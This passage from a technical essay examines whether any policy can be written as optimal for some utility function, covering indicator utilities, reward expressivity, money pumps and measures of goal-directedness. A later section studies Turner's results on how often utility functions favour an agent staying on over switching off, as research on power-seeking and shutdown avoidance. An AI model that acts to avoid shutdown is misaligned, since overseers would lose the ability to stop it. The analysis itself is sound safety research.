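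In the button example, the policies "press at step n" approach the policy "never press" as n grows. Their values approach 1, but the value of "never press" is 0, and this drop causes the failure. The argument needs only *upper semicontinuity*, a weaker condition than continuity, which requires that a limiting trajectory is never worth less than the limit of the utilities of the trajectories approaching it. The indicator of π satisfies this condition because it only jumps upward at a limit. Trajectories that follow π for longer and longer before departing all have utility 0, and the trajectory they approach has utility 1.

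Discounting gives the button example an optimum. If we multiply the payment at step n by 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, the value of pressing later and later approaches zero, which is also the value of never pressing. The best step to press is 4, which is worth about 0.547, compared with 0.540 for step 3 and 0.525 for step 5. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) state the general condition for rewards. Every environment has a deterministic optimal policy if the rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and percepts (observations together with rewards).

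Having infinitely many actions can leave an agent with no best choice even when the history is finite. If an agent names one positive whole number n and gets utility 1 − 1/n, no choice is optimal, because a larger number always gives more. The policy "name 7" is still uniquely optimal for the utility function that assigns 1 to naming 7 and 0 to naming anything else.

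## Which other policies are optimal too?

A constant utility function makes every policy optimal, so any policy is optimal for some utility function. This one-line proof also covers randomising policies, infinite histories and continuous actions, without the changes the indicator needed.

The proof is short because a policy that ties for best still counts as optimal, and all policies tie under this utility function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a reward function "trivial" if it gives all policies the same value. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, notes that every policy is optimal if every state has the same reward. Turner's agents never stop, so no trajectory can collect more reward by lasting longer.

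Requiring U to vary doesn't help much, because a non-constant U can still make every policy optimal. In the coin example, let U be 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whichever button the agent presses. Every policy then has value ½. Being optimal for U tells us something about a policy only if some other policy has a lower value under U.

### How strong can the claim be?

The table lists five versions of the claim, from weakest to strongest, for finite histories in a given environment.

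| What we want U to achieve | Policies for which such a U exists |
|---|---|
| π is optimal | all |
| π is optimal and U is not constant | all, if there are at least two possible observations |
| π is optimal and some other policy is not | those that never take some available action at some reachable history |
| π is uniquely optimal | those that are deterministic at every reachable history |
| π is uniquely optimal from every history | those that are deterministic at every history |

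The third row needs a proof. The support indicator gives π a value of 1. If π never takes some action at a history it can reach, then a policy that follows π up to that history and then takes that action has a lower value. So π is optimal and the other policy isn't.

Suppose π takes every available action with positive probability wherever it goes. By Kuhn's theorem, π is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random before the start, with every deterministic policy having a positive probability of being picked. The value of π is therefore an average of the values of all deterministic policies, with positive weights. Such an average can equal its largest value only if all the values are the same, so if π is optimal, every policy is optimal. A language model gives every token a positive probability, so any trajectory utility function that makes the model optimal also makes every other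 policy optimal, including one that types the letter q until the text ends.

For the fourth row, the indicator works for deterministic policies, and the linearity argument excludes policies that randomise at a reachable history. The last row also requires that following π be strictly better than acting differently at any history the agent could still reach, even after a mistake. The indicator doesn't meet this condition because it gives all continuations the same utility after a departure, but the departure score does.

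*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) makes a similar distinction for discounted rewards. It calls a policy "uniformly optimal" if it is optimal from every starting state, and compares this to subgame perfection in game theory, where players must have good plans even for positions they never reach.

### Which sets of policies can be exactly the optimal ones?

A designer may want a utility function for which several acceptable policies are optimal and no others are. For finite histories in a given environment, such a function exists exactly when a list of permitted actions describes the set of acceptable policies. The list has at least one action for each history, and a policy belongs to the set if it takes only permitted actions at the histories it can reach.

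To prove one direction, take such a list and let U be 1 if every action in the trajectory is on the list and 0 otherwise. Policies that take only listed actions have value 1, and any policy that might take an unlisted action has a lower value.

For the other direction, start with any U. Let loss(h, a) be the amount by which taking action a at history h lowers the highest expected utility the agent can still get. A loss is never negative, and at least one action at each history has a loss of 0. For any policy π′,

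(highest possible value) − V(π′) = Σ P′(h) × π′(a | h) × loss(h, a),

where the sum runs over all histories and actions, and P′(h) is the probability that π′ reaches h. This holds because the environment's moves can raise or lower what the agent can still get, but on average they leave it unchanged. Only the agent's losses lower the average. So π′ is optimal exactly when it takes only zero-loss actions at the histories it reaches, and these actions form the list.

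One of Grand-Clément's examples shows why the phrase "at the histories it can reach" matters. An agent chooses action 1, which leads to room 1, or action 2, which leads to room 2. In room 1 it wins by taking action 1 again, and in room 2 it wins by taking action 2 again. "Always 1" and "always 2" both win every time. But an agent that takes its first action from "always 2" and its second from "always 1" arrives in room 2, takes action 1 and loses. "Always 1" includes the bad instruction "take action 1 in room 2", but it still wins because it never enters room 2.

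This can't happen with policies that are optimal from every state. Turner proves that if we take one such policy's actions in some states and another's in the rest, the result is also optimal from every state. The set of these policies therefore contains every combination of the best actions in each state. With ten states and two best actions in each, a list of 20 state-action pairs describes 1,024 policies. The number of best actions in any state also divides the number of policies in the set, so an environment with two actions per state can't have exactly three optimal deterministic policies.

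In the coin example, each deterministic policy can reach both histories, "heads" and "tails". The list can permit button 0, button 1 or both at each history, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible lists. The four deterministic policies form 15 nonempty sets, so the other six are never the optimal set. They are the four sets of three policies, the pair 00 and 11, and the pair 01 and 10.

With two tosses, only a tiny fraction of the sets are possible. Once we ignore instructions that a policy never uses, there are 64 different deterministic policies, which form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ nonempty sets. For each result of the first toss, there are 9 possible lists for the second toss if only the first button is permitted, 9 if only the second is, and 9 × 9 = 81 if both are. This gives 9 + 9 + 81 = 99 lists per result, and 99² = 9,801 in total.

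### The same button whatever the coin shows

The policies 00 and 11 press the same button whatever the coin shows. No utility function makes them the only optimal policies. Suppose both are optimal for some U. Because 00 is optimal, button 0 must be a best choice after heads and after tails, and because 11 is optimal, so must button 1. The policies 01 and 10 also use only these best choices, so they are optimal too.

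We can also see this from the values. Each trajectory contributes once to each side of the equation

V(00) + V(11) = V(01) + V(10),

since both sides equal ½ × (U(H0) + U(H1) + U(T0) + U(T1)). If 00 and 11 both have the highest value, the other two can match their total only by having the highest value as well.

A different U wouldn't help. Suppose one agent picks between the plans 00 and 11 at random before the toss, and another picks between 01 and 10. Both produce each of the four trajectories a quarter of the time, so they have the same expected utility under any U. The first agent's plan always ignores the coin and the second's never does, but a trajectory can't show this because it records the action for only one result of the toss.

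People care about properties like this. For example, an employer may want a program to treat job applicants from two towns alike. If the program sees only one applicant, whom it accepts or rejects, no utility function over the possible histories makes exactly the even-handed policies optimal. Histories with several applicants help somewhat, because U can then penalise accepting people from one town and rejecting people from the other. But a program that accepted everyone or rejected everyone depending on the first applicant's town would still avoid the penalty.

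Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found the same obstacle for rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Their example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) calls this the "entailment" case.

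In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any direction will do. No reward on positions and moves can rank the four acceptable policies above all the others. A trajectory utility function can, unlike in the similar-looking coin problem, because the agent makes all its moves within one history. The list permits any direction at the first step and only the chosen direction afterwards. Subramani and colleagues give a similar case, in which the policies AB and BA tie for first place and AA and BB tie for last. Rewards on the current step can't express this ranking, but reward machines, which keep track of what has happened so far, can.

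Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a reward could make exactly those policies optimal. They tested 200 sets in each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings, no such reward existed for some of the sets. This was more common when the policies in a set differed more from each other.

They also prove that a set can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function works in all of them. A list of permitted actions at each history avoids this problem, since the indicator of the list works in every environment.

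A designer could instead require only that every acceptable policy beat every unacceptable one. In the coin example, the sets of three policies pass this looser test. For instance, if U is 1 for pressing button 0 and 0 for pressing button 1, policy 00 has value 1, policies 01 and 10 have value ½, and policy 11 has value 0, so the first three all beat 11. Thirteen of the 15 sets pass. The pair 00 and 11 still fails, because its total value always equals that of 01 and 10, so 00 and 11 can't both beat the other two.

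Two utility functions together can single out policies 00 and 11, which one utility function can't do. Let the first give 2 to H0, −2 to T0 and 0 to the other trajectories, and let the second be its negative. The first has an expected value of 0 for policies 00 and 11, 1 for policy 01 and −1 for policy 10. If we accept a policy only when both expected values are at least 0, the only deterministic policies that pass are 00 and 11. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that rewards with several components can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. But an agent that has to pass several tests at once is no longer maximising the expected value of a single utility function.

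### From optimal sets to full rankings

A utility function also ranks the policies that aren't optimal. There are 4! = 24 ways to rank the four deterministic policies in the coin example without ties, but only eight of these rankings can come from a utility function.

Let x be the amount a policy gains by pressing 0 instead of 1 after heads, and let y be the same for tails:

x = ½ × (U(H0) − U(H1)), y = ½ × (U(T0) − U(T1)).

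Compared with policy 11, policy 01 is worth x more, policy 10 is worth y more and policy 00 is worth x + y more. The ranking therefore depends only on whether x is positive or negative, whether y is positive or negative, and which of them is larger in size. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rankings:

| Best policy | Possible rankings |
|---|---|
| 00 | 00 > 01 > 10 > 11 and 00 > 10 > 01 > 11 |
| 01 | 01 > 00 > 11 > 10 and 01 > 11 > 00 > 10 |
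| 10 | 10 > 00 > 11 > 01 and 10 > 11 > 00 > 01 |
| 11 | 11 > 01 > 10 > 00 and 11 > 10 > 01 > 00 |

The other 16 fail in one of two ways. Eight place both 00 and 11 above both 01 and 10, or the reverse, so the two pairs' totals can't be equal. The other eight alternate between the pairs. One of these is 00 > 01 > 11 > 10. Since 00 beats 01, pressing 0 must be better after tails, but since 11 beats 10, pressing 1 must be better. A person could hold this preference if what they wanted after tails depended on what the agent would have done after heads. Expected utility over trajectories can't represent this, because no trajectory includes both a press after heads and a press after tails.

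A biased coin changes x and y, but the same eight rankings are possible as long as the coin can land either way. If we allow ties, 17 of the 75 possible rankings can occur: the eight above, eight where exactly one of x = 0, y = 0, x = y and x = −y holds, and one where all four policies tie.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* reports a count of 12 out of 24 for an environment that looks similar. It has two states, 0 and 1, and action 0 or 1 moves the agent to the state with that number. The agent starts in either state with equal probability and continues forever with a discount factor of ½. Policy 01 takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, so it stays where it starts. Policy 10 switches state at every step. Rewards depend only on the current state and action.

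If we add up how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, the values satisfy

V(00) + V(11) = 1.5 × V(01) + 0.5 × V(10).

As before, this excludes the eight rankings in which one pair beats the other outright and allows the eight that were possible for the coin. But because the weights on the right are unequal, it also allows four of the alternating rankings. One of these is 10 > 11 > 01 > 00, which no utility function produces in the coin example. If actions 0 and 1 earn rewards of 0 and 3 in state 0, and 2 and 1.2 in state 1, the four policies are worth 5, 3.3, 1.2 and 1, in that order. This ranking is possible here because what the agent does in state 0 affects how often it visits state 1 and what happens afterwards, so the better action in state 1 can depend on the rest of the policy.

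With a utility function over whole trajectories, all 24 rankings of the four policies are possible in this two-state environment. Policies 00, 10 and 11 each produce some trajectory that none of the other three produces. We can therefore fix the value of policy 01, then raise or lower the values of the others one at a time. In the coin example, two policies share each trajectory, so we can't change the value of one without changing the value of another.

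Rewards on states can be even more restrictive. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can move to A or B from either of two states, and the policy chooses A from the first and B from the second. For this to be the only optimal policy, A would have to be better than B and B better than A. If they are equally good, other policies are also optimal. The indicator utility avoids this problem because the history includes the state the agent came from.

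A general test determines whether a trajectory utility function can produce a given strict ranking of finitely many policies. Suppose we choose a policy at random, with any probabilities, and then shift some probability from lower-ranked policies to higher-ranked ones. If a utility function produces the ranking, this shift must raise expected utility. So if some such shift leaves the probabilities of all trajectories unchanged, no utility function produces the ranking. Otherwise, by a standard theorem about linear inequalities, some utility function does. For rewards on states, Turner leaves open which rankings are possible in general, although Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that checks any particular one.

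We can therefore rank any one deterministic policy first, but we can't then rank the rest however we like. If 01 is the unique best policy for the coin, 10 must be the worst, because it presses the wrong button whichever way the coin lands. We can still choose only how 00 ranks against 11.

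## What must the utility function be able to see?

So far, U could give a different number to every trajectory. Most utility functions people write down are coarser. An investor's may depend only on the final bank balance, and a chess program's only on who won. We say that U *sees* a feature of a trajectory if U is allowed to depend on it.

Suppose that in the coin example U depends only on which button is pressed, so it has just two values, U(0) and U(1). Policy 01 presses 0 after heads, which is optimal only if U(0) ≥ U(1), and 1 after tails, which is optimal only if U(1) ≥ U(0). Policy 01 can therefore be optimal only if the two values are equal, in which case every policy is optimal. Policies 00 and 11 can still be uniquely optimal.

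The indicator utility needs more information. It checks whether each action is the one π prescribes, so U must be able to depend on every action and on everything the agent had observed when it chose that action. In our notation a trajectory ends with an action, so this information is the whole trajectory. If one more observation arrived after the last action, U could ignore it.

If the agent always has at least two actions, U's input must distinguish every pair of different trajectories. Otherwise, U cannot represent the indicator of some deterministic policy. For any two different trajectories, a policy can follow the first and depart from the second, either where their actions differ or at the first action after their observations differ. That policy's indicator is 1 on the first trajectory and 0 on the second, so U cannot equal it if both trajectories give U the same input.

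U may not need to see as much for a particular policy. For the indicator of policy 01, U only has to see whether the button matches the coin (0 with heads or 1 with tails). When U can't see enough to express the indicator, another utility function may still make the policy optimal. For example, suppose U sees the coin only when the agent presses 1, so H0 and T0 must have the same utility x. Policy 01 is uniquely optimal if U(H1) < x < U(T1), and each of the other three policies is uniquely optimal for some other ordering of these numbers.

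The weakest form of the claim holds under any restriction that still allows a constant U, because every policy is optimal for a constant U. Restrictions matter only if we require U to be non-constant or to make the policy uniquely optimal.

### A chooser that goes in circles

An agent receives one of three offers, each with probability ⅓, and keeps the item it chooses. It takes A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A.

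If U sees only the item the agent ends up with, the three choices require

U(A) ≥ U(B) ≥ U(C) ≥ U(A),

so all three items have the same utility. There are 2³ = 8 ways to respond to the three offers. Six of them follow a ranking of the items from best to worst, and each of these is uniquely optimal for a U with the same ranking. The other two go in circles, one in each direction, and both are optimal only when everything else is too.

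If U also depends on the offer, it assigns utilities to six trajectories instead of three outcomes. The indicator is 1 for taking A from the offer "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A", and 0 for the other three trajectories. The circular chooser then has value 1, and the other seven policies have values of ⅔, ⅓ or 0. The inequalities no longer form a loop, because taking A over B and taking A over C are now different trajectories and can have different utilities.

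*Coherence of Caches and Agents* works through a similar cycle, in which a system trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. A utility function over the system's final holdings must rate all three equally. If we also require the system to choose at random between tied options, no such function fits, because this system always makes the trade. The post adds that U can still vary if there are outcomes outside the cycle. For example, if our chooser also always refuses a fourth item, D, then a U that gives 1 to A, B and C and 0 to D makes the policy optimal. This U explains the refusals of D but not the choices among A, B and C.

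In an online argument about the draft of Dewey's paper, one reader offered the circular chooser as a counterexample to the claim that any agent can be written as a utility maximiser, since no numbers for A, B and C reproduce its choices. Another replied that a utility function must take in what the agent senses and remembers. Otherwise it couldn't represent someone's preference for jam after eating a peanut butter sandwich. The first reader had already granted that separate numbers for each combination of offer and choice would work, but complained that this writes the agent's decision procedure, including any mistakes, into U. Both were right, given their different assumptions about what U may take as input. Dewey's proof uses the more permissive assumption.

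### Charging for each swap

Suppose the agent starts with ten cents and one of the items. It pays one cent each time to swap B for A, C for B, and A for C. This time U depends only on the final item and balance, and for any given item, U is higher when the balance is higher.

Write U(A, 9) for the utility of ending with A and nine cents. The agent's swaps and its liking for money together require

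U(A, 9) ≥ U(B, 10) > U(B, 9) ≥ U(C, 10) > U(C, 9) ≥ U(A, 10) > U(A, 9).

Each ≥ comes from a swap the agent makes, and each > comes from its preference for more money. The chain implies that U(A, 9) is greater than itself, so no U fits. Even the weakest form of the claim fails here, because the preference for more money rules out a constant U.

Suppose the agent gets three chances in a row to swap. Starting with A, it pays to swap for C, then for B, then for A again. It ends with A and seven cents, when it could have had A and ten cents by refusing every swap. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

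If U doesn't have to favour money, then setting U to minus the final balance makes all three swaps uniquely optimal, because the agent prefers to have fewer cents. We can rule out this U by supposing that the agent also refuses to pay a cent for any swap in the opposite direction. The three purchases and three refusals then give six inequalities that form a loop, so U must assign the same number to all six combinations of an item with nine or ten cents.

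The indicator can be used again once U's input includes what the agent started with and which swap was on offer. It assigns 1 to accepting the three swaps and to refusing the reverse ones, and 0 to anything else. An agent that completes the cycle and loses three cents then gets the highest possible utility.

### Utility over observations only

A utility function may depend on the observations but not the actions. We add one more observation after the last action so that this action can affect the utility.

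Suppose an agent presses a button and then sees whether a lamp lights. Button 0 lights the lamp 90% of the time and button 1 lights it 20% of the time. If U is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark, pressing 0 is uniquely optimal, with an expected utility of 0.9 against 0.2. If we swap the two utilities, pressing 1 is uniquely optimal, with 0.8 against 0.1. So each of these two policies is uniquely optimal for some U, even though the lamp isn't enough to tell for certain which button the agent pressed.

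Now add a third button that lights the lamp half the time. A button that lights it with probability p has expected utility

U(dark) + p × (U(lit) − U(dark)).

The best button is the one with the highest p if lit is better than dark, and the one with the lowest p if dark is better. The third button is optimal only if the two utilities are equal, and then all three buttons tie. Randomising between buttons 0 and 1 in the proportion 3 to 4 also lights the lamp half the time, so every U over observations gives this mixture and the third button the same expected utility. For a single choice, an action can be uniquely optimal only if no mixture of the other actions produces the same probabilities of observations. So a twitch that doesn't affect what the agent later observes can't be uniquely optimal if the agent could also have stayed still.

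If U is defined over observations, one U also no longer works in every environment in general, as the earlier example of a lamp wired to either button showed. Such a U can make a policy π optimal in every environment only if it makes every policy optimal in every environment. Suppose U rates one sequence of observations above another that starts with the same observation. An environment could show that first observation, then continue with the worse sequence if the agent does what π prescribes and with the better one otherwise, so π isn't optimal in that environment. If π is optimal in every environment, then, U can depend only on the first observation, which arrives before the agent acts, so every policy is optimal.

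### Utility over world states only

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* separates four things an agent's utility might depend on: states of the environment, observations, the agent's own internal states, and actions. A state of the environment can include facts the agent never observes, such as a letter in a locked drawer. But it may not include the history that led to it, and the indicator depends on that history.

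Wentworth and Lorell, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, study an agent that sees the full state of a deterministic world and has a utility function that depends only on the final state. They require a policy to do as well as possible from every state at every time. Under this requirement, some policies are optimal only for a constant utility function. For example, suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. If staying in state 1 is optimal, no other state can be better than state 1. The same is true of every other state, so all the states must be equally good.

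The general result chains such equalities together. Suppose the agent can move to either X or Y from each of two states, and an optimal policy moves to X from one and to Y from the other. The highest utility it can reach from X must then equal the highest it can reach from Y, so the final states the policy reaches through X and Y have equal utility. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if equalities like this one link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a constant U, and that otherwise it is also optimal for some non-constant U.

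The theorem requires that different routes can lead to the same state. A commenter on the post illustrated this with a building that has two doors and two prize rooms. An agent that enters by the front door goes to room A, and one that enters by the side door goes to room B. If U depends only on the final room, this behaviour is optimal only if both rooms have equal utility. Policy 01 is the same case, with a coin in place of the door. If the final state also records which door the agent used, there are four final states, and U can be higher for the two that the agent reaches. The theorem also requires that U depend only on the final state. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if we are free to choose rewards for earlier steps, we can make any policy optimal without making all the rewards equal.

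A reader of Shah's essay objected that coherence theorems are really about utility functions that depend only on the state of the world. The reader didn't think the indicator construction would work in an environment whose states contain no log of the agent's actions. Shah replied that this setting assumes an AI system will have preferences over states of the world, and that this assumption first needs a reason. Shah thought there were such reasons, and said the construction was only meant to show that the argument needs one.

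The reader was right about the mathematics for policies like 01, which are optimal only if U is constant over final buttons. But removing the explicit log may not remove all the information it held. Shah told another reader that restricting utility to world states probably wouldn't rescue the argument unless the states were very coarse and included only features that humans care about.

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post explained how a detailed state can serve as a log. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of every particle in 2050 would in principle determine whether the agent had ever used its little finger. A preference for never using that finger is then technically a preference about the state of the world in 2050, although writing it down would mean specifying the speeds of individual air molecules. The commenter considered this an irrelevant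 technicality, because at any measurable level of detail, many different routes lead to the same state. Even a written record of the past may not distinguish these routes, since an agent could do as it liked for 25 years and then hack into the record. If the record were perfectly secure, though, a utility function over final states could reward any course of action, just as a trajectory utility function can.

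### Rewards that see only the latest step

A reward signal can also see too little. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences over histories that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and therefore have a utility function u. We can always turn u into rewards by paying the agent the change in utility that each step brings, which is u(history with the new step) − u(history so far). But working out this reward may require a complete memory of the history. The paper shows that a reward that sees only the latest observation and action is possible when the preferences satisfy one further axiom. If we add a step t to the front of any history h, the utility of the longer history must have the form

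r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is a discount that may depend on the step.

If a policy responds only to the latest observation, its indicator passes this test once we subtract 1 so that an empty history has utility 0. A step that follows the policy gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, so the total utility equals the utility of the remaining steps. A step that departs from the policy gets a reward of −1 and a discount of 0, so later steps don't affect the utility.

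A reward that depends only on the latest step can fail for policies that rely on memory. Suppose there is nothing to observe, and the policy alternates between buttons 0 and 1. If the reward depends only on the latest press and the discount is the same for both buttons, alternating is optimal only if both buttons give the same reward. Otherwise, the agent does best by always pressing the button with the higher reward. The trajectory indicator makes alternating optimal because it also depends on the previous press.

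### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

When U depends only on states, the optimal policy depends on how the environment works, so an observer who knows U learns something about the environment by learning which policy is optimal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out the exact amount of information the observer gains.

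Harwood and colleagues consider an environment with n states and m actions. The agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic, memoryless policy, so there are mⁿ possible policies. The reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. An observer starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. They prove that learning the optimal policy then gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With ten states and four actions, for example, this is 20 bits, which narrows the possibilities to about one part in a million.

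The proof has two parts. First, almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, because two policies have equal value only for a set of transition probabilities with volume zero. Second, every policy is optimal in the same share of environments, because swapping the effects of their actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. The mⁿ policies therefore divide the space of environments into mⁿ equal parts, and learning the policy tells the observer which part the real environment is in. The result holds for discounted rewards, long-run averages and totals over a fixed number of steps, but with a single step it holds only if the agent might start in any of the states.

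We can check this with two rooms and two actions, where only room 2 gives a reward. The environment consists of four probabilities of being in room 2 next, one for each combination of room and action. Being in room 2 is always better than being in room 1, so the optimal policy takes whichever action is more likely to lead to room 2. From the policy, the observer learns which action that is in each room. These are two yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to go either way, so the observer gains two bits, as the formula predicts. The observer doesn't learn how large any of the probabilities are.

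Under the indicator utility of π, π is optimal in every environment, so an observer who knows U can't rule out any environment by being told that π is optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave rewards that depend on actions for future work, and their proof doesn't extend to all of them. The proof swaps the effects of two actions to turn one policy's environments into another's, which doesn't work for the indicator utility because U also depends on which action the agent took.

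Intermediate cases are possible. Suppose the agent acts only once, and action 0 leads to a good room with probability p and action 1 with probability q. The observer initially considers all values of p and q equally likely. The utility is 1 for reaching the good room, plus a bonus c for taking action 0. Action 1 is best only if q − p is greater than c, which has probability (1 − c)²/2 for c between 0 and 1. With no bonus, the two actions are equally likely to be best, and learning which one is best gives one bit. With a bonus of 0.5, action 1 is best only one time in eight, and the average information falls to about 0.54 bits. With a bonus of 1 or more, action 0 is always optimal and the observer learns nothing.

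### Counting the utility functions that favour "off"

The inputs to U also affect how many utility functions favour a given action. Turner compares utility functions over sequences of observations with those over sequences of actions and observations. In his example, an agent changes one pixel of an image at each step, but one possible first move "kills" the agent, so its later actions have no effect on the image.

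A smaller version with four binary steps shows the difference. At step 1, the agent chooses "off" or "on". At each of the other three steps, it presses 0 or 1. A screen shows each press as it happens if the agent chose "on", and stays blank if it chose "off". Everything is deterministic, so the agent can choose whichever possible outcome has the highest utility.

Suppose we assign each outcome a random utility, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Every outcome then has the same chance of being the best, so we only need to count them. If U depends only on what the screen shows, there is one outcome after "off", because the screen stays blank, and there are 2³ = 8 after "on", so the best first move is "off" with probability 1/9. If U also depends on the actions, and the presses after "off" still count as actions, there are eight outcomes after each first move and the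 probability is ½.

| What U sees | Outcomes after "off" | Outcomes after "on" | Probability that "off" is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| every screen | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| every screen and action, with actions logged after "off" | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |
| every screen and action, with the trajectory ending at "off" | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| only the final screen | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

The last row resembles a utility function over final states. Turner likewise finds that the tendency to stay on is strong for utilities over observation histories, weaker for rewards that depend on states, and absent for utilities over histories that also include actions. The gap grows with the length of the interaction. With 20 presses after the first move instead of three, "off" is best with probability 1/1,048,577 if U depends on every screen, but still ½ if U also depends on logged actions.

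Turner's argument doesn't need a probability distribution. If we assign any nine different numbers to the nine possible sequences of screens in every possible order, the largest number goes to the blank sequence in exactly one ninth of the assignments, so "on" is the better first move in the other eight ninths. For any utility function we start with, most ways of shuffling its values give one that favours "on".

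These fractions don't limit which behaviour can be optimal. In every row of the table, a utility function that gives 1 to an outcome after "off" and 0 to everything else makes "off" the best first move. The fractions measure how common such functions are when we assign the numbers without regard to what the outcomes are like. Turner has since described the comparison as technically correct but practically irrelevant to making AI safe, partly because real policies aren't optimal.

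The third row shows that letting U depend on the actions isn't enough to produce the ½. There must also be as many different action sequences after "off" as after "on". If switching off ends the trajectory, no further actions are recorded, so U can assign only one number to "off".

In a debate with Turner on this point, another researcher argued that we could add a log of actions to any environment, and that such a minor addition shouldn't change whether agents tend to avoid being shut down. Turner replied that such a log would be strange, because it has to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed, which an ordinary security camera wouldn't do. Turner also pointed out that utility functions carried over from the environment without a log don't depend on the log's contents. In the four-step example, such a function gives the same number to all eight sequences of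 presses that follow "off", since the screen is blank in all of them. The probability that "off" is best is then 1/9 again, even though the log is complete.

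## What does the result show about agents, and about resistance to shutdown?

In the online argument about Dewey's draft, one reader also objected to the proof itself. The reader pointed out that the maximiser in the proof only runs a copy of the original agent and labels whatever it does "utility 1". The reader compared the labelling to a cog that turns without driving anything, and called the result a "Texas sharpshooter" utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Another reader replied that the proof needs the labelling because the machine wouldn't be a utility maximiser without it.

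The objection refutes the idea that this utility function explains the agent's behaviour or helps us predict it. To predict a twitching robot's next move from its indicator function, we need to know which trajectories get a 1, and we can only find that out by learning what the robot does. The theorem still holds, because it implies nothing about what goes on inside the agent.

A maximiser for the indicator doesn't have to contain the original agent as a separate part. In the one-toss example, a machine could store the numbers 1, 0, 0 and 1 for H0, H1, T0 and T1, and press the button with the higher number after the toss. The numbers cause its behaviour, since swapping the first two would make it press a different button after heads. But the numbers and policy 01 can each be worked out from the other, so the utility function is the policy in another notation.

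### How long is the description?

We can make this precise by counting bits. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that calculates x. If U is the indicator of a deterministic policy π, and the number of rounds and the possible observations and actions are given, then

K(U) ≤ K(π) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on π. This is because a short, fixed program can turn π into U by checking a trajectory's actions against π.

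A program can also recover π from U. At any history where the agent has followed π so far, the program can try each action and search for a continuation with utility 1. Only π's action has one. So K(π) is at most K(U) plus another constant, if we count only π's instructions for histories where the agent hasn't departed from π. The shortest descriptions of the indicator and the policy are therefore about the same length.

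For some policies this is very long. With 20 coin tosses, a policy needs instructions for 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 histories it can reach, so a policy with no pattern takes about 2.1 million bits. Almost all policies need about that many, because there are far fewer short programs than policies. Fewer than one policy in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter. With 300 tosses, the list of instructions would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

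The commenter who had found the flaw in Shah's match score pointed out that nobody can build a machine that stores such a list, so the machines people do build come from the small minority of policies with short descriptions. The commenter thought this could rescue much of the argument that intelligence leads to goals. Shah replied that a robot that twitches at random is easy to build, though it has no goal. A policy with a short description doesn't need a goal either. For example, Shah describes an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A.

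A short description of the policy isn't enough to show that an agent has a goal. Measures of goal-directedness compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues call a system a "device" if we describe it by its responses to inputs, and an "agent" if we describe it by the function it optimises. They use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each kind of description is, given the behaviour.

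Suppose that each extra bit of description halves the prior probability, and that adding "maximise the indicator of" to the description of a policy makes it ten bits longer. The direct description then starts out 1,024 times as probable as the longer one. Both fit the behaviour perfectly, so no observation can change that ratio.

The comparison can give a different result for a robot that finds its charger in any maze. Listing one of four moves for each of 100 squares in 1,000 mazes takes 200,000 bits. "Take the shortest route to the charger", plus a method for finding routes, is far shorter and also covers mazes that aren't on the list. We could shorten the direct description by including the route-finding method, but then it would describe a planner with a goal.

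A 2019 reply to Shah's essay assigned a utility function to every object in the universe. It also proposed, roughly, that a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling the system as an expected utility maximiser. This excludes the twitching robot, because a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that models the world and works out that twitching has the highest utility. The choice of programming language can change the program lengths by a constant, so some borderline cases have no definite answer.

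The reply's writer also offered a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it that way is your best way of predicting it. Shah objected that an argument for danger based on this version would also apply to laptops. Many people predict their laptop best by treating it as pursuing some goal, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. The shortest-program version avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much the observer knows. But it tests for goals rather than danger, and a mouse would pass it. The reply's writer accepted this and suggested that danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes.

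### What if every choice has a different outcome?

Philosophers worried about the same kind of triviality long before the debate about AI. James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) starts from the fact that "utility" and "preference" have no single agreed meaning. Someone forecasting what a corporation will do can take utility to mean profit, and decision theory then yields predictions that could turn out to be false. Dreier asks what utility could mean if decision theory is supposed to be a theory of practical rationality.

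Dreier considered "maximise your expected utility" misleading advice, because people have a utility function to maximise only if their preferences satisfy the axioms of decision theory, and in that case they are already maximising it. The useful advice is to obey the axioms. But this is useful only if people can disobey them, and Dreier saw that a fine enough description of outcomes could make that impossible.

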